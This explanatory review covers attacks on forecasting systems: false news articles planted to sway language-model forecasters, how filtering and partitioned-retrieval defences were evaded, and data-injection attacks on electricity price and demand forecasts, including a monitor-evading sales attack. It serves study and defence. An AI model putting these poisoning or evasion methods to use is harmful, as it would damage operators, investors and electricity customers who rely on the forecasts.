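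For Texas Instruments, one model forecast a rise of 4.0% when a false report of a supply contract came first, and a fall of 6.5% when a false report of a lawsuit came first. The effect was usually smaller. Across all the questions, swapping the order of the articles changed the share of forecasts that followed the main article by nine percentage points. The conflict between the articles appeared in 83% of the models' explanations, but the forecasts remained just as decisive.

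### When average accuracy hides the attack

On the stock questions, the models predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time without the attack and 52% with it. The attack lowered accuracy from 50% to 15% when the attacker's direction was wrong and raised it from 46% to 86% when that direction was right. The attacker was right on about half the questions, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

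A hypothetical fund bets at even odds that an event will happen if the forecast probability is at least 60%, and bets against it if the probability is at most 40%. Otherwise it doesn't bet.

| Event | Stake | Does it happen? | Forecast and result without attack | Forecast and result with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | Yes | 70%, wins | 30%, loses |
| B | $1,000 | Yes | 30%, loses | 70%, wins |
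| C | $1,000 | No | 70%, loses | 30%, wins |
| D | $10,000 | No | 30%, wins | 70%, loses |

Two of the four forecasts are right and the Brier score is 0.29 both with and without the attack, but the attack turns the fund's $18,000 gain into an $18,000 loss. This attacker knew enough to push the two large bets the wrong way. An attacker without that knowledge could still profit by buying an asset before the fund's order raises the price. Small changes matter most near the thresholds. Raising a forecast from 58% to 62% would cause a bet, while raising it from 45% to 55% would not.

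Average accuracy reveals some attacks. Only 15% of the events in Lu and Zhang's questions happened, so pushing every forecast towards yes usually made it less accurate. Five false articles per question worsened the Brier score of their most accurate forecaster from 0.18 to 0.43 when the articles pushed towards yes, but left it at 0.18 when they pushed towards no. An operator who checked the accuracy of past forecasts would have noticed the push towards yes but not the push towards no.

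### Several articles that agree

Lu and Zhang also measured how the effect grows as the attacker publishes more articles. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, an archive of 17.4 million news articles and three forecasters built on small open models. With their basic forecaster, one false article moved 56% of opposing forecasts past 50% towards yes. Five false articles moved 74% and ten moved 89%. Part of this effect comes from the additional coverage, because five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30%.

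Five false articles raised the forecast for the question about Tether from 15% to 95%, even though one fabricated report quoted an analyst called Jane Doe at "XYZ Investment Bank". The average forecast rose by about 21 percentage points whether the researchers labelled the articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure sites.

Their second forecaster used the same model with instructions to distrust speculation and reports from a single source. It also kept fewer articles, all with a relevance rating of at least 5. It was more accurate without an attack but easier to manipulate. Five false articles raised its average forecast by 22 percentage points after subtracting the effect of balanced articles, compared with 18 for the basic version. The stricter relevance test removed a larger share of genuine articles than of false ones, so 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false,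 compared with 4.1 of ten in the basic version. The warning about single sources may also have helped little when the attacker supplied five articles.

These small models were poor forecasters to begin with. Even the more accurate version had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by forecasting 15% for every question. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the best systems, but Zhang and Stadie's tests of stronger models support the same conclusion.

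With the stronger models, extra false articles mattered mainly because they made the search more likely to find one. Three false articles reversed confident forecasts no more often than one did. Publishing eight versions of the same article instead of one raised the chance that the search found one from 21% to only 28%. Publishing four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles, such as the company's earnings or the wider economy, raised it from 25% to 59%.

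### Defences and who can use them

The simplest defence is a list of approved publishers. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most common publishers in their archive, false articles from obscure sites had no measurable effect, and accuracy without an attack didn't fall. The same articles regained their full effect once the researchers put approved publishers' names on them. An operator therefore needs to verify where each article came from, for instance through digitally signed feeds. Even then, an attacker might pay an approved press-release service to distribute the story.

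Lu and Zhang also filtered out text that was unusually predictable to a language model. The filter removed every false article, along with 5% of the genuine ones, but it caught only 31% of the false articles when they were generated with more randomness.

Zhang and Stadie tested a filter in which the forecasting model removes any passage it classifies as fabricated. They also tested partitioned retrieval, which splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. A single false article can affect only one forecast. If the other seven lie between 20% and 40%, the median stays in that range whatever the eighth is.

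| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed by one false article | Decisions changed when there is no attack | Decisions changed by rerunning the undefended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 23% (74% without the defence) | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 14% (82% without the defence) | 21% | 9% |
| Both together | 11% | 29% | 9% |

The 11% figure comes from a test in which the system ran its own searches, so it isn't directly comparable with the two figures above it.

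The last two columns show the harm the defences do on ordinary days. Some decisions change whenever the system is rerun, but more change when a defence is added. The filter removed almost every invented article, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of a set of genuine articles with fresh news. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to use new information.

An attacker can get around each defence separately. Under partitioned retrieval, four false articles written from different angles reached several parts of the archive and reversed 38% of opposing forecasts. To get past the filter, the researchers changed one fact in a genuine article. These altered articles were less persuasive than wholly invented stories but harder to detect. The filter removed only 35% of them, and they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether or not the filter was used.

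The two defences together stopped both attacks when the attacker published four articles. Using them required 48 calls to a language model per forecast instead of one, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages. With 16 versions of an altered article, the reversal rate rose from 7% to 18%, which met the researchers' criterion for defeating the defence. However, the reversal rate was 9% on a rerun without an attack, and because the test used only 42 questions, the difference between 9% and 18% could be due to chance.

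Partitioned retrieval requires control of the archive. A company can partition a news collection that it maintains, but a system that searches the open web can't partition the web. Both deployed designs search the open web, so of these two defences they can use only the filter.

Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one independent source reports, but they didn't test this. Some stock traders were apparently already using a similar check in 2013.

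### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

At 13:07:50 New York time on 23 April 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press account falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Hackers had taken over the account, and the US Department of Justice later attributed the tweet to a member of a conspiracy linked to the Syrian Electronic Army. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, report that a Toronto-listed fund tracking the S&P 500 share index fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. The fund recovered equally quickly after journalists said the account had been hacked. According to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, the index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

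How much automated trading contributed is unclear. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, writes that a program searching for words such as "explosion" and "White House" started the selling, although regulators hadn't identified the firm responsible. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people sold first and programs then joined in, because the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet and most trading programs respond within milliseconds (Fortune, 2013). The delay doesn't rule out a program having started the selling, since a small firm's program might have been slower than the high-frequency traders'.

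Baldauf and Mollner's trading records show that faster traders were better at avoiding trades at outdated prices, so slower traders made more of them. The records don't show who began the selling. A week later, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said in *Meltdown Moments* (2013) that high-frequency traders had probably made money in both directions, but he made no finding on the cause. It is reasonable to conclude that a false text moved real prices and that automated trading probably made the fall faster, but not that a program started it.

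According to Rogow, some traders avoided the crash because their programs looked for confirmation in other verified sources, the locations of tweets and wider market movements, and stopped trading when they found none. Such a check depends on the sources being independent. If a program only counted the articles reporting an event, an attacker could pass the check by publishing several.

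## How the optimiser turns a false prediction into a harmful action

After an attacker changes a forecast, the harm depends on how the optimiser uses it. Some large errors leave the action unchanged, while much smaller ones reverse it. Both can happen to a factory that buys electricity for only two hours.

The factory needs to buy 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) over two hours, with at least 2 and at most 8 in each hour. The true prices are €40 per MWh in the first hour and €60 in the second. The best plan is to buy the maximum of 8 MWh in the cheaper first hour and the other 2 in the second, for a total cost of 8 × 40 + 2 × 60 = €440.

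| Forecast prices | Squared forecast error | Plan (MWh) | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40, €60 | 0 | 8, 2 | €440 | €0 |
| €70, €90 | 1,800 | 8, 2 | €440 | €0 |
| €51, €49 | 242 | 2, 8 | €560 | €120 |

Adding €30 to both forecasts adds €300 to the expected bill for every possible plan, so the same plan is still the cheapest. Forecasts of €51 and €49 are much closer to the true prices, but they put the hours in the wrong order, so the factory buys 8 MWh in the expensive hour and pays €120 more than necessary. Forecasts of €1 and €500 would be far from the true prices but would not raise the factory's bill, because they put the hours in the right order.

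The €30 shift is harmless only because the factory has to buy 10 MWh whatever the price. Suppose it could instead buy any amount from 2 to 8 MWh in each hour, and each MWh let it make goods worth €65. At the true prices it would buy 8 MWh in each hour and earn 8 × 25 + 8 × 5 = €240. With the false forecasts of €70 and €90, it would expect to lose money on every MWh, so it would buy the minimum of 2 MWh in each hour and earn €60, which is €180 less.

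### Corners of the permitted region

If the factory buys x MWh in the first hour, it has to buy 10 − x in the second. Its expected bill under forecasts p̂₁ and p̂₂ is

p̂₁x + p̂₂(10 − x) = 10p̂₂ + (p̂₁ − p̂₂)x

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at one end of the permitted range, either x = 8 or x = 2. Only the sign of p̂₁ − p̂₂ determines which end.

Larger linear programs work the same way. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is always optimal. Liu describes the forecasts that lead to a given corner as a cone, because multiplying all the prices by the same positive number never changes the plan. The plan stays the same however far a forecast moves within its cone, but jumps to another corner if the forecast crosses into another cone. The factory has two cones, one for forecasts in which the first hour is cheaper and one for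 forecasts in which the second is. To move the forecast from the first cone to the second, an attacker has to close the €20 gap between the prices, for example by raising the first by €10 and lowering the second by €10.

Although the plan jumps, there is a limit to how much harm a small price error can do. Liu gives this bound:

regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · ‖x*(ĉ) − x*(c)‖

The regret is at most the size of the forecast error times the size of the change in the plan. At the forecast prices, the chosen plan costs no more than the truly best plan, so any extra cost at the true prices comes from the difference between forecast and true prices, applied to the quantities that changed. For forecasts of €51 and €49, the error has a length of about 15.6 and the change in the plan has a length of about 8.5. The bound is 132, not far above the actual regret of 120.

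Decisions that a small change in the forecasts can reverse therefore tend to cost little when they are wrong. If the true prices were €49 and €51, moving each forecast slightly more than €1 towards the other would reverse the plan, but the mistake would cost only 6 × €2 = €12. An attacker who can move price forecasts only slightly can do little harm, provided the forecasts were accurate to begin with.

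### When the false number is in a constraint

The bound doesn't cover forecasts that enter a constraint. Suppose a grid has two generators, with capacities of 90 and 30 megawatts. The operator must decide in advance which to switch on, and must have enough capacity to cover the forecast demand plus a 3% reserve. True demand will be 100 megawatts.

With a correct forecast of 100 megawatts, the operator needs 103 and switches on both generators. With a forecast of 87, the operator needs 89.6 and leaves the second generator off. When demand reaches 100, the first generator can supply 90, and the customers who need the other 10 lose power unless the second generator can start in time. A forecast of 88 would have required 90.6 megawatts, so both generators would have been on and nobody would have lost power.

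The reserve lets the running generators cover true demand up to 3% above the forecast. Beyond that, the outcome depends on the sizes of the generators, which is why an error of 12 megawatts does no harm here and an error of 13 megawatts causes a blackout for some customers.

An equal error in the other direction would not change the operator's decision. A forecast of 113 requires 116.4 megawatts, so the operator switches on both generators, as with the correct forecast. On a quieter day, when true demand is 80, a forecast of 93 would make the operator run the second generator unnecessarily. Suppose that costs €2,000 for an hour, and each MWh of lost supply costs customers €10,000. The blackout then costs €100,000. An operator can turn down excess capacity within minutes, but needs a generator that starts quickly to cover a shortage. Liu's shop, which should order more than the average demand,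 faces a similar imbalance.

A large enough overestimate can still cause trouble. A forecast of 117 requires 120.5 megawatts, more than both generators can provide, so the optimiser finds no permitted schedule even though the grid could easily meet the true demand. The outcome then depends on the operator's backup procedure. In simulations, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* changed temperatures by a few degrees and produced both lost supply and infeasible schedules.

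Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, in which demand moves from the constraints into the objective. Liu warns against using the dual to apply results about false prices to false demand predictions, because the dual's solution depends on the demand that actually occurs, and the operator has to commit to a schedule before knowing it.

### A false price forecast for German industry

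Kortmann and Cramer (2026) carried out a realistic version of the factory example in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* Demand response means moving electricity use to cheaper hours, which can save energy-intensive plants money if they forecast prices well.

Kortmann and Cramer's price forecaster is a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its inputs. It uses the previous day's prices and the official forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind to predict Germany's 24 hourly prices for the next day. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024, except for November 2024, which they kept for testing.

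A linear program then schedules production to minimise the electricity bill. The plant must make a fixed amount each day, stay above half its normal power and respect limits on how fast it can change its output. It can store three hours' worth of product, and the store must be half full at the start and end of each day. The researchers varied the plant's spare capacity from 5% to 50%, since a plant with more spare capacity can move more production into hours when electricity is cheap.

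They tested two attacks, both of which take ten small gradient-sign steps. The untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from what it would have been. The mirror attack pushes it towards a false price profile that turns cheap hours into expensive ones:

target price = daily mean − 3 × (original forecast − daily mean)

For the two-hour factory, where the mean price is €50, prices of €40 and €60 would give targets of €80 and €20. The attack only has to move the forecast far enough towards these targets to change which hour is forecast to be cheaper.

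The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack but much less financial harm. In one example, it shifted the whole day's prices down together, while the mirror attack turned the price profile upside down. Kortmann and Cramer attribute the difference in harm to the linear program, whose best corner stays the same when all the prices are scaled. A shift isn't quite the same as scaling, but it is harmless here because the plant's total production for the day is fixed, as the factory's was.

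They measured the size of an attack by ε, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of an input. At an ε of 0.1, the largest attack they thought a person might overlook, plants kept at least about 90% of their savings. They also adapted the scheduler to four real industrial processes. The table gives the results of the mirror attack for November 2024, with the share of savings lost in brackets.

| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost at ε = 0.1 | Extra cost at ε = 0.5 |
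|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At an ε of 0.5, the aluminium plant would have paid less by ignoring prices and running steadily all month. Under the untargeted attack at the same ε, all four processes still kept more than 60% of their savings.

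Plants with more spare capacity saved more without an attack, so they had more to lose. A plant with 5% spare capacity saved 3.2% of its bill, and one with 50% saved 8.3%. A strong mirror attack eliminated the 8.3% saving, because plants with more spare capacity follow the false prices more closely. But unless the attack was very strong, all the plants lost a similar share of their original savings.

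The attack's effect also depended on the season. At an ε of 0.5, the most flexible plant still saved money in summer, but its savings fell to about zero in winter. Solar power makes summer prices dip so much around midday that the attack could not easily invert the price profile.

A real attack could do more or less damage than the 90% figure suggests. The attacker knew all the forecaster's internal parameters, which a real attacker rarely would. But the mirror attack is a simple rule that ignores the plant's storage and production limits, and Kortmann and Cramer expect better-designed attacks to do more damage. They chose the limit of 0.1 by looking at plots of the altered inputs. An automated detector might catch smaller changes, and larger ones might go unnoticed at a plant where nobody looks at the inputs.

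### Aiming at the decision itself

To do as much damage as possible, an attacker has to take the optimiser into account. Suppose the factory's forecaster lowers its price by €2 for every extra gigawatt of wind, and the attacker can change the wind figure for each hour by up to 5.5 gigawatts. Each forecast price can then move by up to €11, which gives four extreme attacks:

| Change to the two prices | Forecast | Squared error | Regret |
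|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | €51, €71 | 242 | €0 |
| Down, down | €29, €49 | 242 | €0 |
| Down, up | €29, €71 | 242 | €0 |
| Up, down | €51, €49 | 242 | €120 |

An attacker who tries only to increase the forecast error has no reason to prefer the last attack to the other three. An attacker who aims at the regret faces a problem with two levels:

choose δ to maximise c · x*, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x* minimises m(z + δ) · x over all permitted plans

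The attacker controls the inputs in the upper problem, and the factory's optimiser solves the lower one. The same structure appears in economics when one company sets its price knowing how its competitors will respond. Maximising the true cost c · x* also maximises the regret, since the attack doesn't affect the cost of the best plan. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a 2023 review, describes an attack of this type that uses false weather data to manipulate a renewable energy forecast and maximise economic cost and carbon emissions.

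*Learning Active Constraints to Efficiently Solve Linear Bilevel Problems* (2020) explains that the usual way to solve a two-level problem is to replace the lower problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a plan satisfies exactly when it is optimal. This leaves a single problem for a standard solver. If the predictor and everything else are linear, the new problem is also linear except for some yes-or-no variables, and solvers can generally handle it.

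The yes-or-no variables come from the limits on the plan. For each limit, the solver has to work out whether the plan is right at the limit or the limit has no effect on the cost. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of limits. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) runs into this difficulty with almost the same calculation as the attacker's, but uses it to tell grid operators what change in the inputs would have led to a different schedule.

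Decisions to switch generators on or off cause a further difficulty, because the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions don't apply directly to problems with on/off choices. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) describes a common workaround, which lets the on/off variables take values in between. The answer to the altered two-level problem may be too high or too low, so someone using this method to test a grid wouldn't know whether it overstated or understated the damage.

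The method also assumes that the lower problem always has a solution. *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Integrated Electricity-Gas Systems* (2023) gives a small counterexample in which an attacker moves some of the reported demand from one place to another and leaves the operator with no feasible schedule. A standard two-level attack would miss this case, which could be among the most harmful.

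### Why the gradient is zero

Attackers usually follow gradients instead of solving such problems exactly, but here the gradient is zero for both inputs, so the gradient-sign method has no direction in which to step. If the attacker changes a wind figure by 0.1 gigawatts, the forecast price moves by 20 cents, but the factory buys the same amounts and the true cost stays at €440. The attacker would see no effect until the forecasts crossed, when the cost would jump by €120.

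Researchers who train predictors on regret have the same problem, and attackers can borrow their solutions. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) describes two main approaches. One of them smooths the optimiser by adding a curved term to its objective. For the factory, adding (μ/2)(x₁² + x₂²) to the expected bill gives

x₁ = 5 − (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / 2μ, or the nearest limit if this is below 2 or above 8

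With μ = 5 and forecasts of €40 and €60, the factory buys 7 MWh in the first hour. A small change in either forecast now changes the plan slightly, so the attacker can use the gradient to design an attack. But the smoothed factory pays €460 where the real one pays €440, and an attack designed for the smoothed factory may not work on the real one.

Reducing μ makes the smoothed optimiser more like the real one but can bring the zero gradient back. With μ = 1, the formula gives 15 MWh, the limit cuts this to 8, and small price changes again have no effect. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) found the same problem in simulations of choosing the most valuable item from a list, where the gradient of the regret was zero whenever μ was below 1. *You Shall Pass* (2023) shows that curved problems can also have zero gradients when the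 solution is at its limits.

The other approach is to disturb the forecast and see how the decision changes. Suppose the attacker repeatedly adds random noise, with a standard deviation of €20, to the difference between the two forecast prices and averages the resulting costs. With the original forecasts, the noise reverses the plan about 16% of the time and the average cost is €459. If the attacker narrows the difference from €20 to €10, the plan reverses 31% of the time and the average rises to €477. From this rise, the attacker can tell that narrowing the difference helps. According to *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026), every existing method that can learn the costs in problems with whole-number decisions relies on disturbances of this sort. They take a lot of computation, because each trial means solving the optimisation problem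 again.

An attacker can also train a smooth imitation of the whole system. In *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, Cramer (2024) did this for a battery that profits by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The attacker does not know the price forecaster or the optimiser but can see the input demand data and the resulting trades. The attacker trains a model to predict the trades directly from the demand data, then uses the model's gradients to push the battery towards a constant schedule, which earns nothing from price differences.

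In tests on every day of 2019, the battery's profits fell quickly and turned into losses when its price forecaster was a neural network. They fell more slowly with a simple linear model, but the battery also earned considerably less with that model when there was no attack. The losses with the neural network look worse than most of those Kortmann and Cramer found, even though the attacker knew less. But the studies used different data and attack targets, so comparing them doesn't establish that attacks without inside knowledge are more effective.

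### Farhat's comparison of training methods

Farhat used smoothed gradients of this kind for the attack on regret. In the knapsack test, a linear model predicts the value of each of a day's 48 half-hour periods from eight inputs, including the weather and expected demand. The periods have different weights, which total 240, and the optimiser picks the most valuable set within a weight limit of 60 or 120. The knapsack models that made the best decisions before the attack were the most vulnerable to it.

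The two-hour factory suggests why good decisions might be so fragile. Suppose a predictor outputs €49 and €51 when the true prices are €40 and €60. The factory still makes the right choice, so the regret is zero and training on regret would not correct the forecasts. An attacker can then reverse the plan by moving each forecast slightly more than €1, and the mistake still costs €120 because the true prices are €20 apart. Training on forecast error would have moved the predictions towards €40 and €60, where the attacker would have to move each one by slightly more than €10. This fits Farhat's finding that, on the portfolio and shortest-path problems, models with accurate forecasts were hard to harm with either attack.

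Robustness varied by method. In the knapsack test, the well-known SPO method resisted the attack on forecast error but not the attack on regret. Two methods that compute their gradients by perturbing the forecast were among the most robust to both attacks, at both weight limits.

Choosing a training method on this basis would be risky. Farhat attacked each model using the same approximate gradient that had trained it. If that gradient is a poor guide to the regret, the attack will fail and the model will look robust, even if a better attack would succeed. The test therefore partly measures the quality of the attack. Using one strong attack on every model would help to separate that from the model's robustness.

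Farhat also counts a model as robust if the attack changes its results very little. By that measure, a model whose regret rises from 20% to 21% counts as more robust than one whose regret rises from 2% to 10%, though an operator would prefer the second because its regret is still lower. In all three test problems, the prediction is in the objective, so the comparison doesn't cover false demand or any other error in a constraint.

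### Choosing the wrong decision in advance

An attacker can pick a particular wrong decision and look for the least noticeable way to cause it, rather than maximise the damage. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) applies this approach to forecasting models that assign a probability to every possible outcome and update those probabilities as new data arrives. As in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, the false data has to give the attacker's chosen decision a higher expected utility than any other.

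In one example, a company is deciding whether to place an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it pays off only if there are more than about 105 visitors. The forecast is about 80 visitors, which would mean an average loss of about 24, so the company should decline. The attacker adds a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision. The model extrapolates these as the start of an upward trend, its forecast rises above 105, and the company buys the advertisement.

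In another example, a supermarket orders stock for the weekend. With the true sales figures, the best order is 136 units. An attacker who falsifies the previous three weeks of sales reduces the order to 116, about 15% less.

Naveiro adds a monitor that compares how well the supermarket's model and an alternative model predict recent sales. The monitor raises an alarm if the supermarket's model does much worse over any recent run of days. An attacker who made the smallest possible change to the sales figures, measured by Euclidean length, set off the alarm. A second attacker, who tried to keep the monitor's readings normal, made the weekend sales figures decline gradually over the three weeks. This led the supermarket to place the same order, 116 units, without setting off the alarm.

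These attacks don't need gradients. The attacker starts with any false data that causes the wrong decision and changes it at random, keeping changes that make the data look more normal to the monitor and occasionally accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. This is practical for a few weeks of sales figures but would be slow for thousands of inputs. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the victim's model, data and preferences, which Naveiro suggests an insider might have. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) later developed gradient-based attacks that can change either a single forecast or the whole probability distribution. Changing the whole distribution matters for decisions such as stock orders, which depend on the chance of unusually high demand as well as on average demand.

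### Optimisers that find errors without an attacker

Forecasting errors can also make an optimiser underestimate its costs when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose the true price is €50 in both of the factory's hours, but the forecasts are €45 and €55. The factory buys 8 MWh in the first hour and 2 MWh in the second, expecting to pay €470, but it pays €500. It has no regret in the technical sense, because every plan would have cost €500. The bill is higher than expected because the optimiser buys more in whichever hour has the lower forecast, and a forecast is more likely to be the lower one if its error is downward.

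Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Write Â(x) for the estimated cost of action x, and suppose that every estimate is correct on average. Then

average of the lowest Â(x) ≤ true cost of the best action

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. The gap tends to grow as the optimiser considers more options. If every option is really worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages 0.85, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of a thousand 3.24. The effect is smaller when some options are clearly better than others. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their earlier figures after finding a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

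The curse can be much worse when the optimiser searches over the predictor's own inputs, as when engineers train a model to predict a design's performance and then look for the design with the best prediction. An attacker who wants a high forecast looks for the change δ that maximises m(z + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The engineers' optimiser runs nearly the same search for the design z that maximises m(z), but it can search the whole design space rather than only near a real example. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) notes that optimisers tend to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because the model's errors there make those designs look better than they are.

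In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in aircraft wing design. A learned model predicts a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while a detailed airflow simulation takes about 30 hours of processor time. Each wing has 38 adjustable features. One optimiser queried the learned model 4,096 times and then simulated the 32 designs with the best predictions. The simulation gave a valid result for none of these designs at a low load, 26% at a medium load and 37% at a high load. Most failures across the study occurred because the software couldn't build the grid of points it needs around the wing, or because the airflow calculation didn't finish.

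The learned model had trained only on successful simulations. Its predictions of lift and drag were often good, and when the optimiser's final choice worked, it was slightly better on average than that of a similar optimiser that learned from the simulations as it ran. But the second optimiser got valid results from 77% of its simulations at medium and high loads. The first went wrong mainly by ignoring a constraint that the predictor didn't include. A grid operator who schedules too little capacity for the true demand makes a similar error. Yang and colleagues caution that a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing couldn't be built.

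Predicting the failures was also difficult. Yang and colleagues trained models to recognise designs that would fail, and rated the models' accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.65 to 0.71 on existing records, but between 0.41 and 0.75 on designs that optimisers had proposed. In another run, an AI agent built its own extra predictor during the search. That predictor's estimate for a wing was about 12% too high, while the original model's was within 0.5%.

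One remedy is to keep the search close to known designs. The glider study rejects any wing that is too far, on average, from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. This limits how far the optimiser can exploit the predictor, but it can also exclude good designs, because the data may contain few examples from the region where the best ones are, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out. A strict distance limit might have ruled out the best wing in the WingBench tests, which had an average lift-to-drag ratio of 34.0 over three speeds, compared with 29.4 at a single speed for the best wing in the existing dataset.

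## Experiments on electricity grids

Grid operators plan supply in two stages. The day before, they solve a problem called unit commitment to decide which generators to switch on and when. They do this early because many plants take hours to start. On the day itself, they solve a second problem, called economic dispatch, to decide how much each running generator should produce. If the running generators can't meet demand, operators cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. This is called load shedding.

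In symbols, the day-ahead problem is roughly:

choose u and p to minimise C(p) + S(u), subject to Σp = ΣL̂ in every hour

Here u records which generators are on, p is their output, C is the running cost, S is the cost of starting and stopping, and L̂ is the forecast demand at each place. Each generator also has a maximum output, a limit on how fast it can change its output (its ramp limit) and a minimum time that it must stay on or off. Each power line has a limit too. On the day, the problem becomes:

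choose p and s to minimise C(p) + K(s), subject to Σp + Σs = ΣL

where L is the actual demand, s is the demand that the operator sheds and K is the cost of shedding it. The operator can now use only the generators that the first problem switched on. An attacker who falsifies L̂ therefore does harm through u, without touching any equipment.

### False temperatures and Swiss demand

Yize Chen, Yushi Tan, Ling Zhang and Baosen Zhang simulated the whole chain from false inputs to damaging actions in their 2019 paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the security of demand forecasts in grid operation before. They trained a recurrent neural network to forecast demand, using hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and weather data for cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne. Demand ranged from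 about 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts, and the network's average error on new data was 1.58%.

The attacker changed only the temperatures fed to the forecasting model. With changes of at most 1°F, the forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, and with changes of up to 5°F it moved by more than 1,200. An attacker who estimated the model's gradients by querying it did about as well as one who knew its parameters.

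A shift of 500 megawatts is at least 5% of Swiss demand. At PJM, a real change of one degree on a hot day moves demand by less than 2% of the summer peak. The two grids differ, but these figures suggest that the Swiss forecaster responded more strongly to false temperatures than actual demand would to real temperature changes. The attacker could choose a different temperature change for every hour, and a neural network may respond to such patterns in ways that do not appear in ordinary weather.

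Chen and colleagues then ran two standard test networks on the false forecasts. The smaller has 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Its generators could supply more than 1.5 times the year's peak demand, and the operator kept a reserve of 3%. With the original forecasts, the operator never had to shed load.

The attacker chooses locations to attack one at a time. Each time, it looks for lines and generators that are close to their limits and picks the most vulnerable demand point nearby. It calculates one set of false temperatures that raises the forecast there and another that lowers it, solves the commitment problem for each, and keeps the set more likely to change the schedule. The search ends when the schedule changes or the attacker has reached the permitted number of locations.

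An attacker who fully knew the network and changed temperature forecasts by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast at a single location was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the network and picked locations at random also caused shedding, but had to falsify forecasts at more locations.

On these days the grid had plenty of generators, but too many of them were off because of the false forecasts. At other times, generators with enough capacity were running but couldn't raise their output quickly enough, or a power line reached its limit.

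Chen and colleagues present results for a single day on the larger network, which has 118 buses. Falsifying the forecasts at five or ten places led the operator to leave several generators off, which overloaded lines and caused some load shedding. One day can't show how often this would happen. The counts for the smaller network don't measure how much load was shed, since a day counts the same whether the operator cuts off a village or a city.

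### Whether the operator could correct the schedule

The simulation goes straight from the day-ahead schedule to the actual demand, with no new forecast in between. A real operator would receive new weather data and meter readings throughout the day, and PJM's dispatchers adjust the demand forecast by hand. If a false forecast for 6 p.m. is 1,200 megawatts too low, and the operator notices at 10 a.m. that demand is running high, any spare plant that can start within eight hours can still help. The test network also has no neighbours from which to import power.

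An attacker could keep falsifying the weather feed, but that wouldn't change the readings from the grid's own meters. A more careful attacker might falsify only the evening temperatures, so that the morning's forecasts turned out right and gave no warning. The operator's time to respond would then depend on when better information about the evening arrived. Chen and colleagues don't test either case, so their figure of 100 days is better evidence of how often a false forecast produces a bad schedule than of how often customers would lose power.

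The attack also relies on query access, which an outsider may not have. An appendix describes an alternative in which the attacker trains a substitute model, but this requires historical records with the same inputs as the operator's.

### The cost in Texas

Most false forecasts would raise costs without causing a blackout. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimated these costs with demand and generator data from Texas. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the forecasting model and could alter the data on past demand and temperatures by a few per cent. A 5% alteration raised three months' generation costs by about 17%. When the researchers scaled up wind and solar power to more than 40% of supply, the increase was 23%.

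A 3% attack barely changed the cost of electricity in most hours, and it lowered the cost in some, mainly around 7 or 8 a.m. The largest increases came mostly between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when demand was high and the operator was already using expensive plants.

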